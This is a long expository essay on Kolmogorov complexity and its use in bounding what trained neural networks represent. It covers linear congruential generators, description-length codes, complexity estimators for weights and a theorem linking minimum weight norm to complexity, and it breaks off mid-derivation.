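# Kolmogorov complexity and what a trained neural network can represent

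## The shortest program that generates the data

Kolmogorov complexity measures how much information a single object contains. The object can be anything a computer can store as a string of bits, such as a text, a picture or a list of numbers. Its Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. A string of a million ones has a very low complexity, since a one-line loop can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, since even the shortest program that prints it has to contain nearly the whole record.

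Three people had the idea independently in the 1960s. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, used program lengths to assign probabilities to sequences, which is the basis of Solomonoff induction. Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, first published in Russian in 1965, sought a measure of the information in individual objects. Chaitin asked in 1966 how long the shortest program for an arbitrary binary sequence is.

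The idea is relevant to neural networks because a trained network is itself a recipe for producing outputs. A neural network is a long calculation that turns input numbers into output numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored, adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sums. Large networks have many billions of weights. Training usually starts from random weights. The training procedure feeds the network some examples, measures how far its outputs are from the right answers, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Nobody writes the resulting calculation by hand, but *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) simply calls trained models computer programs. If the training data also came from a program, the generating program,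 we can ask whether the weights could hold that program and whether training would put it there. Answering either question requires an exact definition of a program's length.

### A small generator

Here is a generating program simple enough to follow by hand. Start at 7 and apply the rule

next = (5 × current + 3) mod 16

over and over, where "mod 16" means the remainder after division by 16. Five times 7 plus 3 is 38, which leaves 6. From 6 the rule gives 33, which leaves 1. The first eight values are 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5 and 12. The next eight are 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13 and 4, and then the sequence comes back to 7 and repeats forever.

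Rules of this form are called linear congruential generators, and they are an old and common way to make numbers that look random. The course notes *Random-Number Generators* use this one as a toy example. Its period of 16 is the longest possible, because there are only 16 remainders and the sequence starts over once a value repeats. Hull and Dobell proved that a rule with multiplier a, increment c and modulus m visits all m values exactly when c and m have no common factor, a − 1 is divisible by every prime that divides m, and a − 1 is divisible by 4 if m is. Here 3 and 16 have no common factor and a − 1 is 4, so the rule visits all 16 values from any starting value.

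### The definition

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It follows a finite list of instructions for reading and writing symbols on an endless tape. Most Turing machines do one job, but a universal machine can do the job of any other if its input includes a description of that machine. Ordinary programming languages are universal if one ignores the limits of memory, so one can think of Python as the universal machine.

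Fix one universal machine U as the reference machine. For a finite string of bits x,

K(x) = the smallest length |p| of any program p such that U, run on p, outputs x and halts.

Let x be the first million values of the small generator, at four bits each. Stored as a list, they take up 4,000,000 bits, but a Python program of about fifty characters, or 400 bits, can print them. To print a billion values, only the loop's limit has to change. The limit grows by about ten binary digits, while the list grows by almost four billion bits. So for the first n values, K(x) is at most about log₂ n plus a constant.

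That bound applies to the string however it was produced. The program that generated the string need not be the shortest one that could. If a programmer had generated the same values with a thousand lines of clumsy code, K(x) would be the same.

The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x when the machine also receives a second string y as input. The bits of y don't count toward this length. If y is the number n, the program for the first n values no longer has to contain n, so K(x|y) stays below a fixed constant however large n gets. If y is x itself, the program only has to copy its input. If y is a run of unrelated coin tosses, it will almost certainly shorten the program by very few bits, if any. Kolmogorov defined the conditional version first and got the plain one by making y trivial.

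The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length of the shortest program that returns the right output for every input. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) extends the definition to functions this way and, for real-valued functions, requires the program to compute the output to any requested precision. The generator's step is a function from the current value to the next. A program can compute it with the formula or with a table of sixteen entries, which takes 64 bits, and at this size the table is about as short as the formula. But the course notes also list a serious generator with modulus 2³¹, whose table would take more than 66 billion bits, while its formula still fits on one line.

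The definition counts only a program's length and ignores its running time. A ten-line program that needs a trillion years to finish still counts as ten lines, and Kolmogorov himself named this as a disadvantage of the concept. Definitions also differ on how a program ends. Grünwald and Vitányi require each program to mark its own end, so that no valid program is the beginning of another. Shen (2014), in *Algorithmic information theory*, mostly works without that requirement. The two versions of K differ by a term that grows only with the logarithm of the length, which is too little to matter for anything below.

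### Changing the reference machine

Some languages express some things more briefly than others, so K(x) depends on the choice of U. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two universal machines U₁ and U₂ there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c.

To prove this, let p be the shortest program for x on U₂. Since U₁ is universal, it has an interpreter i, a program that makes it behave exactly like U₂. Running i followed by p on U₁ outputs x, and the combined program has length |i| + |p|, so K₁(x) ≤ K₂(x) + |i|. The same interpreter works for every x, so |i| does not depend on x. Swapping the two machines gives the inequality in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter. Solomonoff called the prefix i "translation instructions" in a passage reprinted in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*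 (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025).

A universal machine can be designed to give any string chosen in advance a very low complexity. For example, suppose the single bit 0 prints the whole of *War and Peace*, and every other program starts with a 1 and runs as usual. On that machine the novel has complexity 1. Shen discusses tricks of this kind. They are consistent with the theorem because any interpreter for the rigged machine has to contain the novel, or a program that prints it, so the constant c includes the novel's complexity. K is informative for strings that are long compared with c, which Kolmogorov expected to be in the hundreds of bits for reasonable machines.

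One cycle of the small generator is 64 bits long, shorter than the Python program that prints it. K of that cycle could be 50, 64 or 90 bits depending on the machine, and no machine gives the single correct value. A million values take 4,000,000 bits to write out, while the program that generates them takes 400. Switching between ordinary programming languages changes the program's length by far too little to close that gap.

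### Most strings have no short program

Every string of n bits has a program of roughly n bits that consists of the string and an instruction to print it. Most strings have no program much shorter than that, because each program generates only one string and there are far fewer short programs than n-bit strings.

There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. The number of programs shorter than n − k bits is at most

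1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1.

A program prints at most one string, so fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ strings can have K(x) < n − k. That is fewer than 1 in 2ᵏ of all strings of length n. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself, and fewer than one in a million has a program more than twenty bits shorter. These bounds hold for any string length and any programming language.

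This is why a long run of coin tosses is almost certain to be incompressible, and why Kolmogorov and Chaitin proposed defining a random string as one whose complexity is close to its length. It also shows how unusual the generator's output is. Of the 2^4,000,000 strings that are 4,000,000 bits long, fewer than 2^401 have a program of 400 bits or less.

### Why no program computes K

No algorithm can compute K(x) for every x. Running every program in order of length until one prints x fails because some programs never halt, and no general method can identify them.

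Suppose some program P took any string and returned its complexity. A second program could then go through all strings from the shortest upwards, use P to compute the complexity of each, and print the first one whose complexity exceeds some number m. Such a string exists, since only finitely many strings have programs of m bits or fewer. The second program consists of P, a few fixed lines of code, and the number m, which takes about log₂ m bits to write down (perhaps twice that if it has to mark its own end). If m is large enough, the total is far below m bits. When m is a billion, for instance, the number itself takes about 30 to 60 bits, so the total is below m unless P is almost a billion bits long, in which case a larger m will work. The second program is then shorter than m bits, yet it prints a string whose shortest program is longer than m bits. This is a contradiction, so P cannot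 exist.

Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Computational Complexity*, relates this to an old paradox about the smallest number that no phrase under a certain length can define, since that description is itself such a phrase and seems to define the number. He also recalls a programming course at Columbia University where students competed to write the shortest program for each exercise. They could often see that a program was hard to beat, but they never managed to prove that it was the shortest. Chaitin's theorem partly explains this difficulty: for any sound formal system of axioms, there is a level of complexity that the system cannot prove any particular string exceeds, although nearly all strings do.

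A simple algorithm gives upper bounds on K(x). It runs all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and keeps the shortest one that has printed x so far. That program's length eventually falls to K(x), but there is no general way to tell when it has.

File compressors also give upper bounds on K. A compressed file and the code that unpacks it together form a program for the original, so their combined length is at least K. This bound can be loose. *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 74-byte (592-bit) sequence made from pieces such as "count from 110 to 173 in steps of 3". The standard compressor gzip, which exploits repeated passages and frequent characters, makes the sequence longer. A language model that predicts each number from the ones before it compresses the sequence to 416 bits, not counting the size of the model. A five-part program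 in a small special-purpose language takes 320 bits, not counting the language's interpreter, and even 320 is only an upper bound. So when a compressor fails on some data, the data may have no short program, or they may have a kind of pattern the compressor doesn't exploit.

### Symbol counts and Shannon entropy

The older measure of information is Shannon's entropy, from 1948. It applies to a source that emits symbols with known probabilities, and it gives the average number of bits per symbol that the best code needs:

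H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the symbols and p is the probability of each.

A million values from the small generator make exactly 62,500 full cycles, so each of the sixteen values occurs equally often. With p = 1/16 for every value, H is 4 bits per value, the maximum for sixteen symbols and the same as for a fair sixteen-sided die. By this measure the sequence needs 4,000,000 bits, but a Python program of fifty characters can print it.

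Shannon entropy can capture this pattern if we count pairs of values. The value 7 is always followed by 6, and 6 by 1, so once the current value is known, the entropy of the next is zero. Counting pairs works here because the cycle is so short. The generator with modulus 2³¹ doesn't repeat a value in its first two billion outputs, so a table of past pairs can't help predict the next value until the whole cycle has finished. Yet its rule is hardly longer than the rule for the short cycle. More generally, according to Shen, entropy accounts for statistical regularities, while Kolmogorov complexity accounts for every regularity that an algorithm can express.

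One could also treat the generator as a source that emits its one sequence with probability 1, which makes the entropy zero. Finzi and colleagues stress that in Shannon's theory information comes only from randomness, so an object with nothing random about it has none. Zero is the right answer for a receiver who already knows the rule, but anyone else would still need to be told it.

The two measures are still closely related. Grünwald and Vitányi give a theorem for any source whose probabilities P a program can compute. The average of K(x) over the source's outputs is at least H(P), here the entropy of a whole message, and at most H(P) + K(P) plus a constant, where K(P) is the length of the shortest program that computes the probabilities. For a million tosses of a fair coin, the entropy is a million bits and K(P) is tiny, so the two measures nearly agree. For the generator, the entropy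 is zero, and K(x) consists entirely of the bits needed to state the rule, the starting value and the number of steps.

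## How a set of weights counts as a program

To get an output from a file of weights, a computer needs an interpreter, which consists of the architecture (how many layers there are, how wide they are and how they connect), the code that does the multiplications and additions, and the rules for rounding. The computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, such as 32, 16 or 8, although mathematicians often treat weights as real numbers with endless digits. The interpreter followed by the weights is therefore a finite string of bits that a universal machine can run, which is what the definition of K requires of a program.

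### The upper bound

Suppose a network predicts each item in some data from the items before it, and some of its predictions are wrong. A program can still print the data exactly if it contains a list of corrections. It runs the network, checks whether the list has an entry for the current item, prints the right value and moves on. The shortest program for the data can't be longer than this one, so

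K(data) ≤ |interpreter| + |weights| + |corrections| + a small overhead,

where the bars stand for length in bits. The overhead covers the code that joins the parts and marks where each one ends.

A network can hold the small generator's rule as a table, with one input and one output for each of the sixteen values and a one-bit weight from every input to every output. A weight is 1 if its output value follows its input value in the sequence, and 0 otherwise. Switching on input 7, for example, switches on output 6, the next value in the cycle. The weights take 256 bits, and the network predicts every value correctly. A program that prints the first million values needs the interpreter, these 256 bits, 4 bits for the starting value and 20 bits for the number of steps.

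If damage to one weight stops the network from predicting 15 after 12, it makes one mistake per cycle, or 62,500 in a million values. A list of corrections that uses 20 bits for each position and 4 bits for each right value takes 1.5 million bits. An extra rule that 15 follows 12 would correct the same mistakes with 8 bits and a little code. The network prints the same data with either correction, so the length of each full program is an upper bound on K, but the first bound is much looser.

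Most networks output probabilities rather than single guesses. A suitable code uses −log₂ p bits for an item to which the network gave probability p. That is zero bits for a probability of 1, one bit for 1/2, and about ten bits for 1/1,000. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, point out that the total is exactly the cross-entropy loss, the error that ordinary training of a classifier reduces. Ordinary training therefore shortens the corrections, whereas the minimum description length (MDL) rule is to minimize the combined length of the weights and the corrections.

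The difference is large in practice. Blier and Ollivier imagine a sender who has labelled images and a receiver who has the same images without labels, and they count the bits needed to send the labels. For MNIST, which has 60,000 handwritten digits, a plain list of labels takes 199,000 bits. For CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, it takes 166,000. A network with a million 32-bit weights takes 32 million bits, about 200 times as much as the list of CIFAR10 labels it is supposed to compress. Even after published methods for shrinking networks were applied, the weights took more than 400,000 bits for MNIST and 14 million for CIFAR10, before any corrections. The bound is true in all these cases, but it is useless because the plain list is shorter.

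Even a good bound doesn't show that the weights are the shortest program. A layer of 1,000 hidden units can be reordered in 1,000! ways without changing any output, as long as each unit's connections move with it. A file of weights uses about 8,500 bits to record one of these orders, though the choice makes no difference. Removing this redundancy would still leave others, and Chaitin's theorem is an obstacle to proving that none remain. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves a two-sided relation for one class of networks, but that relation concerns the smallest norm (a measure of the weights' total size) that any suitable weights could have, not the weights that training finds.

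The inequality also gives a lower bound on how many bits the weights must hold when the data have no short program. Networks can learn to reproduce the label of every training image even when the labels are random. Blier and Ollivier point out that such labels are almost certainly incompressible, by the counting argument. A network that reproduces 60,000 random digit labels without error must therefore hold about 199,000 bits in its weights, minus whatever the interpreter contributes.

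### What a fixed number of weights cannot represent

An architecture with 1,000 weights of 8 bits each has 8,000 bits to set, so it can represent at most 2^8000 functions. A function that takes a 13-bit input and answers yes or no has a truth table with one bit for each of the 2^13 = 8,192 inputs, so there are 2^8192 such functions. The architecture can represent at most one in 2^192 of them, or about one in 6 × 10^57, whatever the training method. Choosing the architecture after seeing the table helps little, because a choice among a million architectures adds only 20 bits.

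Allowing a few mistakes doesn't help much either. Fewer than 2^109 truth tables differ from a given one in at most ten places, so the architecture comes within ten mistakes of at most 2^8109 tables, still a negligible share. But if we allow mistakes on a tenth of the inputs, each setting of the weights covers about 2^3840 tables, and counting no longer rules anything out. As before, any information missing from the weights has to be in the corrections.

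In terms of K, every function f that the architecture can represent satisfies

K(f) ≤ 8,000 + |interpreter| + a small overhead.

Nearly all the functions that a network of a given size can't represent have no short program. A billion 8-bit weights couldn't hold the table for the generator with modulus 2³¹, but the generator's formula is short, so the counting argument doesn't rule out a much smaller network that computes it. A particular architecture may still be unable to compute it, for example because it has too few layers.

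### The complexity of the trained weights

So far the weights have counted at full length. They are also a string of bits in their own right, with a Kolmogorov complexity of their own, and training provides a program that prints them. Write w for the weights at the end of training. Anyone with the training code, the data and the random seed (the short number from which a computer generates its "random" choices) can repeat the run and get w. Hence

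K(w) ≤ |training code| + K(data) + |seed| + a small overhead.

The number of weights appears here only as a setting in the training code. Suppose we train a network with a billion 16-bit weights, which take up 16 billion bits, on the output of the small generator. If the training code and every library it uses total ten million bytes, they take up 80 million bits. Describing the data adds about 400 bits, and the seed adds perhaps 64. K(w) is then at most about 1/200 the size of the weight file, whatever the network has learned.

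The repeated training run has to be exact, down to the order in which the processor adds numbers. It also has to generate its random choices from a seed. *SGD Through the Lens of Kolmogorov Complexity* (2021) instead treats the random order in which training goes through the data as fresh random bits. For 60,000 examples, a truly random order takes about 866,000 bits to specify, and each pass through the data needs a new order. A program that generates the orders from a 64-bit seed needs 64 bits for all of them.

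Finzi and colleagues discuss the game-playing system AlphaZero, which learned from no human games, only from the rules and a learning algorithm. Both are short, yet its set of weights is large and it plays at a superhuman level. By the inequality above, K of those weights is small. They argue that this doesn't show AlphaZero learned almost nothing. K ignores running time, so I think it leaves out the enormous calculation needed to get from the rules to the weights.

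The bound is strong only when a short program can generate the data. CIFAR10's training images take about 1.2 billion bits uncompressed, while a network with five million 32-bit weights takes 160 million. For such a network, listing the weights gives a better bound than listing the images and training again.

Weights that fit the training data can also be described without including that data. *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (2021) describes drawing random weights repeatedly from a seeded generator until a draw fits every training example. The seed and the number of the successful draw then identify the weights. If a random draw fits with probability P, the number of draws takes at most log₂(1/P) + 10 bits in more than 99.9% of cases. So if one draw in 2^1000 fits, about 1,010 bits and a short program are enough, even for a network with a billion weights. Nobody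 could carry out this search, but K doesn't depend on running time.

### What random starting weights add

Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld (1990), in *Chaitin-Kolmogorov Complexity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, consider the same accounting when the random choices are truly random. They start with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new input by comparing it with stored examples. Anyone who has the program and the examples can rebuild the classifier, so its complexity is at most that of the program and examples together, plus a constant. This argument fails for a network with random starting weights, because the random choices can affect the function it ends up computing.

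Their simplest case is a single unit learning "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One unit can't represent this function. If all weights start at zero, the unit outputs 1/2 for each of the four input pairs, and training leaves the weights unchanged. If the weights start at small random values, training does change them, and the unit does best by separating one input pair from the other three. The data favours none of the four pairs, so the starting weights determine which one is separated. This adds two bits that were not in the data or the training code.

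The addition can be much larger. Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld imagine a learner that sees a million examples of 32-bit parity (whether a 32-bit input contains an odd number of ones) and learns the rule with 10,000 random exceptions. The rule takes a few words to state. Specifying which 10,000 of the 4.3 billion inputs are exceptions takes about 200,000 bits. In general, the expected complexity of the learned function is at most

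K(data) + K(learner) + H,

where H is the entropy over the functions that the learner could produce from the data.

Averaging the outputs of many networks should remove the extra term, since the average over all random starts depends only on the data and the learner. Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld tested this with 17 small networks trained on the same 200 points, a tenth of which had flipped labels. On 1,000 new points, the networks made between 205 and 254 mistakes, with an average of 223, and their combined output made 200. A perfect classifier would have made 170. The result fits the argument, but the experiment measured mistakes, not complexity, and averaging can also reduce mistakes for purely statistical reasons.

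If a generator with a 64-bit seed determines the random choices, the 10,000 exceptions add at most 64 bits plus the length of the generator's code to K. But they are just as wrong as before, and someone who doesn't know the seed still can't predict where they are.

### Coding data by successive training

Sending the weights is an inefficient way to send labels, as the figures for MNIST and CIFAR10 showed. Blier and Ollivier got far better results with the prequential code, which never sends the weights. The sender and receiver agree beforehand on the architecture, the training procedure and the seed. The sender transmits the first few labels as a plain list, and both sides train the network on them and get identical weights. The sender then encodes the next block of labels using that network's probabilities, and the receiver decodes it. Both train again on all the labels sent so far, and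 they repeat the process until no labels remain. The receiver then has all the labels and can train the final network too.

On the small generator, a learner that memorises which value follows which would start with no steps memorised, so each of the first 17 values would take 4 bits to encode. Those values cover all sixteen steps, so the rest of the million values would need no more bits. The total is 68 bits, plus the learner's own code. On the generator with modulus 2³¹, the same learner would save no bits until the first cycle ended, although that sequence also has a short program.

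With real networks, the successive code took 4,100 bits for the MNIST labels, about 2% of the plain list, and the network reached 99.5% accuracy on new images. The CIFAR10 labels took 45,300 bits, or 27%, with 93% accuracy. The variational code, an older approach that sends weights at limited precision, needed 89,000 bits for CIFAR10. The successive code can do poorly at first because a large network trained on very few examples can predict worse than chance. On CIFAR10, the best network needed 5,000 examples before its total code length fell below that of the plain list, although it was already using fewer bits for each new label after 1,000.

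These lengths do not include the length of the learning algorithm. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) states the full bound, which is that K(data) is at most the length of the successive code plus the length of the learning algorithm. In Blier and Ollivier's setting, the receiver already has the images, so the code bounds the conditional complexity of the labels given the images. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) treats the procedure's length as an upper bound on the joint complexity of the data and the final network, because the procedure produces both.

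A common estimate of how much of that length belongs to the network subtracts the code length of the same data under the final network. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the remainder as the area under the learning curve and above the final loss. For the small generator, it is 68 − 0 = 68 bits, close to the 64 bits of the table that the learner has memorised. But the subtraction needs a justification, because the code encodes only labels and none of the weights.

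Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that, under one condition, the expected difference is at least the expected description length of the trained weights, measured against the distribution of weights that the training procedure would produce if the labels varied. This length is the entropy of the weights given the inputs when training is deterministic, and it excludes the bits due to randomness alone when training is random. The condition is that the trained network gives the actual labels at least as much probability as someone who knew the weights and the training procedure could. It fails if the network fits badly or if the weights nearly identify the labels. The second case is a serious concern for deterministic training at full precision, where changing one label will often change a few digits somewhere in the weights.

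Yang and colleagues couldn't check the condition directly, so they tested whether the difference correlates with the gap between performance on training data and on new data. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.92. Of another 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, three had a negative difference, which can't bound any description length. All three had fitted even their training data badly.

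### Parameters, program and function

A trained network's parameters, function and effective program can each be simple or complex, and the three are easy to confuse. The parameters are the weights themselves, as a string of numbers. The function is the map from inputs to outputs. The effective program is the procedure the weights carry out, disregarding parts that do nothing or duplicate each other.

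A large enough architecture can compute the generator's step with three different settings of its weights. The first stores the step as a table of sixteen entries. The second multiplies by 5, adds 3 and takes the remainder. The third stores the same table but also has 1,000 units whose outputs are never used. All three weight files have the same length because they contain the same number of weights. But the table and the formula are different effective programs, while the idle units change neither the program nor the function. Similarly, a configurable chip's configuration files are all the same size, but the circuits they set up range from trivial to intricate.

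Since the interpreter and the weights form a program for the function f,

K(f) ≤ K(w) + |interpreter| + a small overhead.

A simple function can have complex weights. If each of the 1,000 idle units has sixteen incoming 8-bit weights set by coin tosses, those weights add nearly 128,000 bits to K(w) and nothing to K(f). So a low K(w) guarantees a fairly simple function, but the function can be simple or complex when K(w) is high.

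Predictions on new inputs depend only on the function, but the effective program matters for training. Two sets of weights can give identical outputs everywhere and still respond differently to the next small adjustment, so their outputs can diverge with further training. The hypothesis that training tends to find short effective programs is therefore different from the claim that it finds simple functions. The effective program also matters for recovery, because a network with the table has recovered the small generator's behaviour but not its arithmetic. Unlike K(w) and K(f), however, the effective program has no agreed exact definition.

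### Measuring the weights

Researchers have mostly measured the complexity of real networks by measuring their weights. Running a file compressor on the weights gives a valid but loose upper bound on their complexity. According to *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024), the weights retain random information from initialization and training, so they must be coarsened to remove it before their compressed size is a good measure of what the network has learned.

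The Block Decomposition Method instead relies on a theorem that −log₂ of the probability that a random program prints a string equals the string's complexity, up to a constant. For very small objects, one can estimate that probability by running huge numbers of tiny Turing machines and counting how often each output appears. The largest such survey covered more than 26 trillion machines and took 450 days of processor time. The resulting tables cover binary squares up to 4 by 4. The method cuts a larger matrix into blocks small enough to be in the tables, sums the table values of the distinct blocks, and adds log₂ of the number of times each one occurs.

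In *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity*, Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) applied this to small networks whose weights take only two values. They trained 200 copies of each architecture on different samples of the data and tracked how closely the estimate followed the training loss. For comparison, they did the same with the Shannon entropy of the same blocks. The table gives 95% intervals for the correlations.

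| Data | Weights | Entropy | Block Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 872 | 0.47–0.60 | 0.77–0.86 |
| MNIST digits | 3,872 | 0.74–0.79 | 0.92–0.94 |
| MNIST digits | 21,632 | 0.86–0.87 | 0.92–0.93 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3,872 | 0.03–0.17 | 0.30–0.46 |
| Phone sensor features | 4,544 | 0.68–0.77 | 0.63–0.74 |
| MNIST, shuffled labels | 3,872 | 0.60–0.66 | 0.65–0.71 |
| Random inputs and labels | 3,872 | 0.75–0.80 | 0.74–0.79 |

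Sakabe and colleagues conclude that training these networks is a form of algorithmic compression, but the last two rows make me doubt the simple version of that claim.

The estimate also fell along with the loss when there was no pattern to learn, so a falling estimate alone doesn't show that the network has found one. The advantage over entropy distinguishes the real digits from the controls, where it disappears. It is also absent for the phone sensor data, even though those data have a learnable pattern. Sakabe and colleagues rescaled every curve to run from 0 to 1 before computing the correlations, so the correlations don't show how far the estimate fell.

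The method can overestimate or underestimate a matrix's complexity. If a large matrix is filled with output from a good pseudorandom generator, its blocks look random, so the estimate is high even though a short program can print the matrix. The estimate is too low for a matrix made of 1,000 blocks of just two kinds in a random order, because it includes the complexity of the two blocks and about 18 bits for their counts but omits the order, which takes about 1,000 bits to specify. Sakabe and colleagues warn that the method detects only local patterns and behaves increasingly like entropy as networks grow.

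Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, raise two further objections. Reducing an ordinary network's weights to their signs produces a different object, whose complexity needn't be close to that of the weights. There are also only 65,536 possible 4-by-4 binary blocks in the tables, and if all are equally likely, 95% of them will have appeared after about three million weights. Beyond that point the estimate hardly grows, however much information the matrix contains.

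Their replacement, QuBD, rounds each weight to a whole number, typically of 8 bits, and splits the numbers into planes. The first plane holds the leading bit of every weight, the second holds the next bit, and so on. QuBD applies the block method to each plane and adds the results. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues trained networks of 0.6 to 13.7 million weights on between 100 and 40,000 clothing images. As accuracy rose with more data, QuBD's estimate fell, reaching about 5% of its starting value in the largest network. The sign-based method and gzip showed no comparable relation. In a network learning arithmetic modulo 97, training error vanished within a few epochs (passes through the data), but error on new cases took about 1,000 epochs to disappear, a delay known as grokking. QuBD's estimate stayed high during the delay and fell when the network began to generalise. In another network, the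 estimate rose as overfitting began.

Across 100 pretrained image models, the reduction was concentrated in the leading bits, while the lowest planes looked random. This agrees with a practical test in which five models kept most of their accuracy after rounding to between four and six bits. But QuBD's rounding scale runs from the smallest weight to the largest, so a single outlier can make the leading planes simple. If all weights but one lie between −0.1 and 0.1 and the last is 1, every weight except that one gets the same two leading bits. QuBD also ignores patterns shared between planes, as Bakhtiarifard and colleagues acknowledge, and it inherits the block method's limits on size and arrangement.

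Both groups describe random starting weights as highly complex and training as reducing that complexity. But if the starting weights come from a seeded generator, their true K is at most the length of a short program and a seed, so training has very little to reduce. Training lowers the apparent randomness that a local estimator detects, which isn't K(w), though it may well be related to learning, as the grokking result suggests.

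Mosaic-of-Motifs avoids estimation by building the simplicity in. Bakhtiarifard, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Simplification of Neural Networks with Mosaic-of-Motifs*, divide n weights of q bits into m blocks of s weights, and require every block to be one of k shared patterns, or motifs. A program can then store the motifs and a list of which motif goes where, so

K(w) ≤ ksq + m⌈log₂ k⌉ + a constant,

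where the brackets mean rounding up. Unlike the block method, this formula charges for the arrangement. For a million 32-bit weights in blocks of four, with 25,000 motifs, the motifs take 3.2 million bits and the list takes 3.75 million. The plain file takes 32 million.

On CIFAR-10, a small image model with blocks of two weights and 5% as many motifs as blocks reached 86.99% accuracy, against 86.56% without the restriction, and the upper bound on its complexity was about a third of the plain file's length. Larger blocks with few motifs reduced accuracy. In a run with blocks of four, the most popular tenth of the motifs accounted for 22% of the blocks after one epoch and 35% after 200, so giving common motifs shorter names would lower the bound further. The saving compares two upper bounds. The unrestricted weights may also have a much shorter description than their plain file, and the formula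 doesn't show how the two true complexities compare.

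## Translating programs into weights and back

Programs can also be translated into weights. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Tiberiu Musat starts from a program and looks for the smallest weights that let a looped network run it. Looped networks repeat the same layers and have memory that can grow. For long programs, the smallest possible weight norm depends almost entirely on Kolmogorov complexity.

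### The theorem

The networks in the theorem are transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers at every position of a sequence. In the attention step, each position copies numbers from other positions, and a small network then updates the list at each position separately. Musat's version repeats a single layer. Each repetition adds an empty position to the sequence, after which the network can emit a symbol or halt. All weights are whole multiples of a fixed step δ, so every nonzero weight is at least δ in size. Repeating the layer lets the network run as long as a program needs, and the fixed step stops a single weight from holding unlimited information.

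Choose any power p of at least 1 and measure a network by the total

T = the sum of |w/δ|ᵖ over all its weights w.

With p = 2, this is the sum of squares that weight decay traditionally penalises, in units of the precision. Let N(f) be the smallest T of any looped network that computes the function f. Then

N(f) ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

in the sense that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as K(f) grows. The same holds for a network that prints a fixed string.

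The power p doesn't appear on the right-hand side because nearly all the non-zero weights in Musat's construction are exactly δ or −δ, and a weight of that size adds 1 to the total for every p. N(f) is therefore close to a count of non-zero weights. Zero weights add nothing, so the network can be arbitrarily large. The logarithm comes from the positions of the non-zero weights. In a large enough network, each non-zero weight's position carries about log₂ K bits, so K/log₂ K of them can carry K bits.

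### From weights to a program

Only 16 of the 256 weights in the small generator's table network are non-zero, one for each input. A program can rebuild the network from a list of the output for each input. There are 16 possible outputs, so each entry takes 4 bits and the list takes 16 × 4 = 64 bits, the same as the generator's table.

The general translation works the same way on a network with W non-zero weights. It first removes every neuron that has no non-zero incoming weight, since such a neuron always outputs zero. The W remaining weights can feed at most W neurons, so a row or column address in any weight matrix takes at most about log₂ W bits. The translation then records how many non-zero weights each row contains, using one mark per weight and one separator per row, for a total of about 2W bits. Next, it lists the column of each non-zero weight, at log₂ W bits apiece. It writes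 each weight's value as a count of steps of size δ, which takes at most a number of bits proportional to T. Finally, it adds a program that rebuilds the network and runs it. This program is the same for every network, so its length is a constant.

W is never larger than T, so the pieces add up to

K(f) ≤ T log₂ T + C × T

for some constant C, once T is large enough to absorb the fixed simulator. If T were much smaller than K(f)/log₂ K(f), the right-hand side would be smaller than K(f), which is impossible.

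Counting the weights row by row makes the constant exact. With 1,000 non-zero weights in a matrix of 1,000 rows, the columns take about 10,000 bits and the row counts take 2,000. Specifying both the row and the column of every weight would take 20,000. The encoding in the first version of Musat's paper, from May 2026, specified a layer, a source neuron and a target neuron for each weight. That takes about 3 log₂ W bits per weight, which makes the lower bound on the norm only a third as large.

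A short description of a network also limits how badly it can do on new data, because there are few short descriptions and a bad one is unlikely to fit many examples by luck. Suppose a looped network fits all of n random examples and halts on every input. With probability at least 1 − ε, its error rate on new inputs is below

(T log₂ T + C × T + ln(1/ε)) / n.

For T = 1,000 and a million examples, the first term contributes one percentage point and the second adds a tenth of a point for each unit of C. The number of zero weights doesn't affect the bound, but training rarely leaves many weights at exactly zero. A network with a billion non-zero weights has a T of at least a billion, so the bound exceeds 100% unless there are more than 30 billion examples.

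### From a program to weights

The simplest way to put a program into weights is to use one weight per bit, positive for a 1 and negative for a 0. The May version did this, so a program of n bits needed n non-zero weights plus a constant. The upper and lower bounds then differed by a factor of about log n. The November version removes this difference by making every stored weight equal to δ and encoding the information in the weights' positions.

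There are "b² choose k" ways to fill a b × b matrix so that exactly k entries are δ and the rest are zero. Suppose we number these arrangements in a fixed order and read the program's n bits as a number. If there are at least 2ⁿ arrangements, the arrangement with that number identifies the program.

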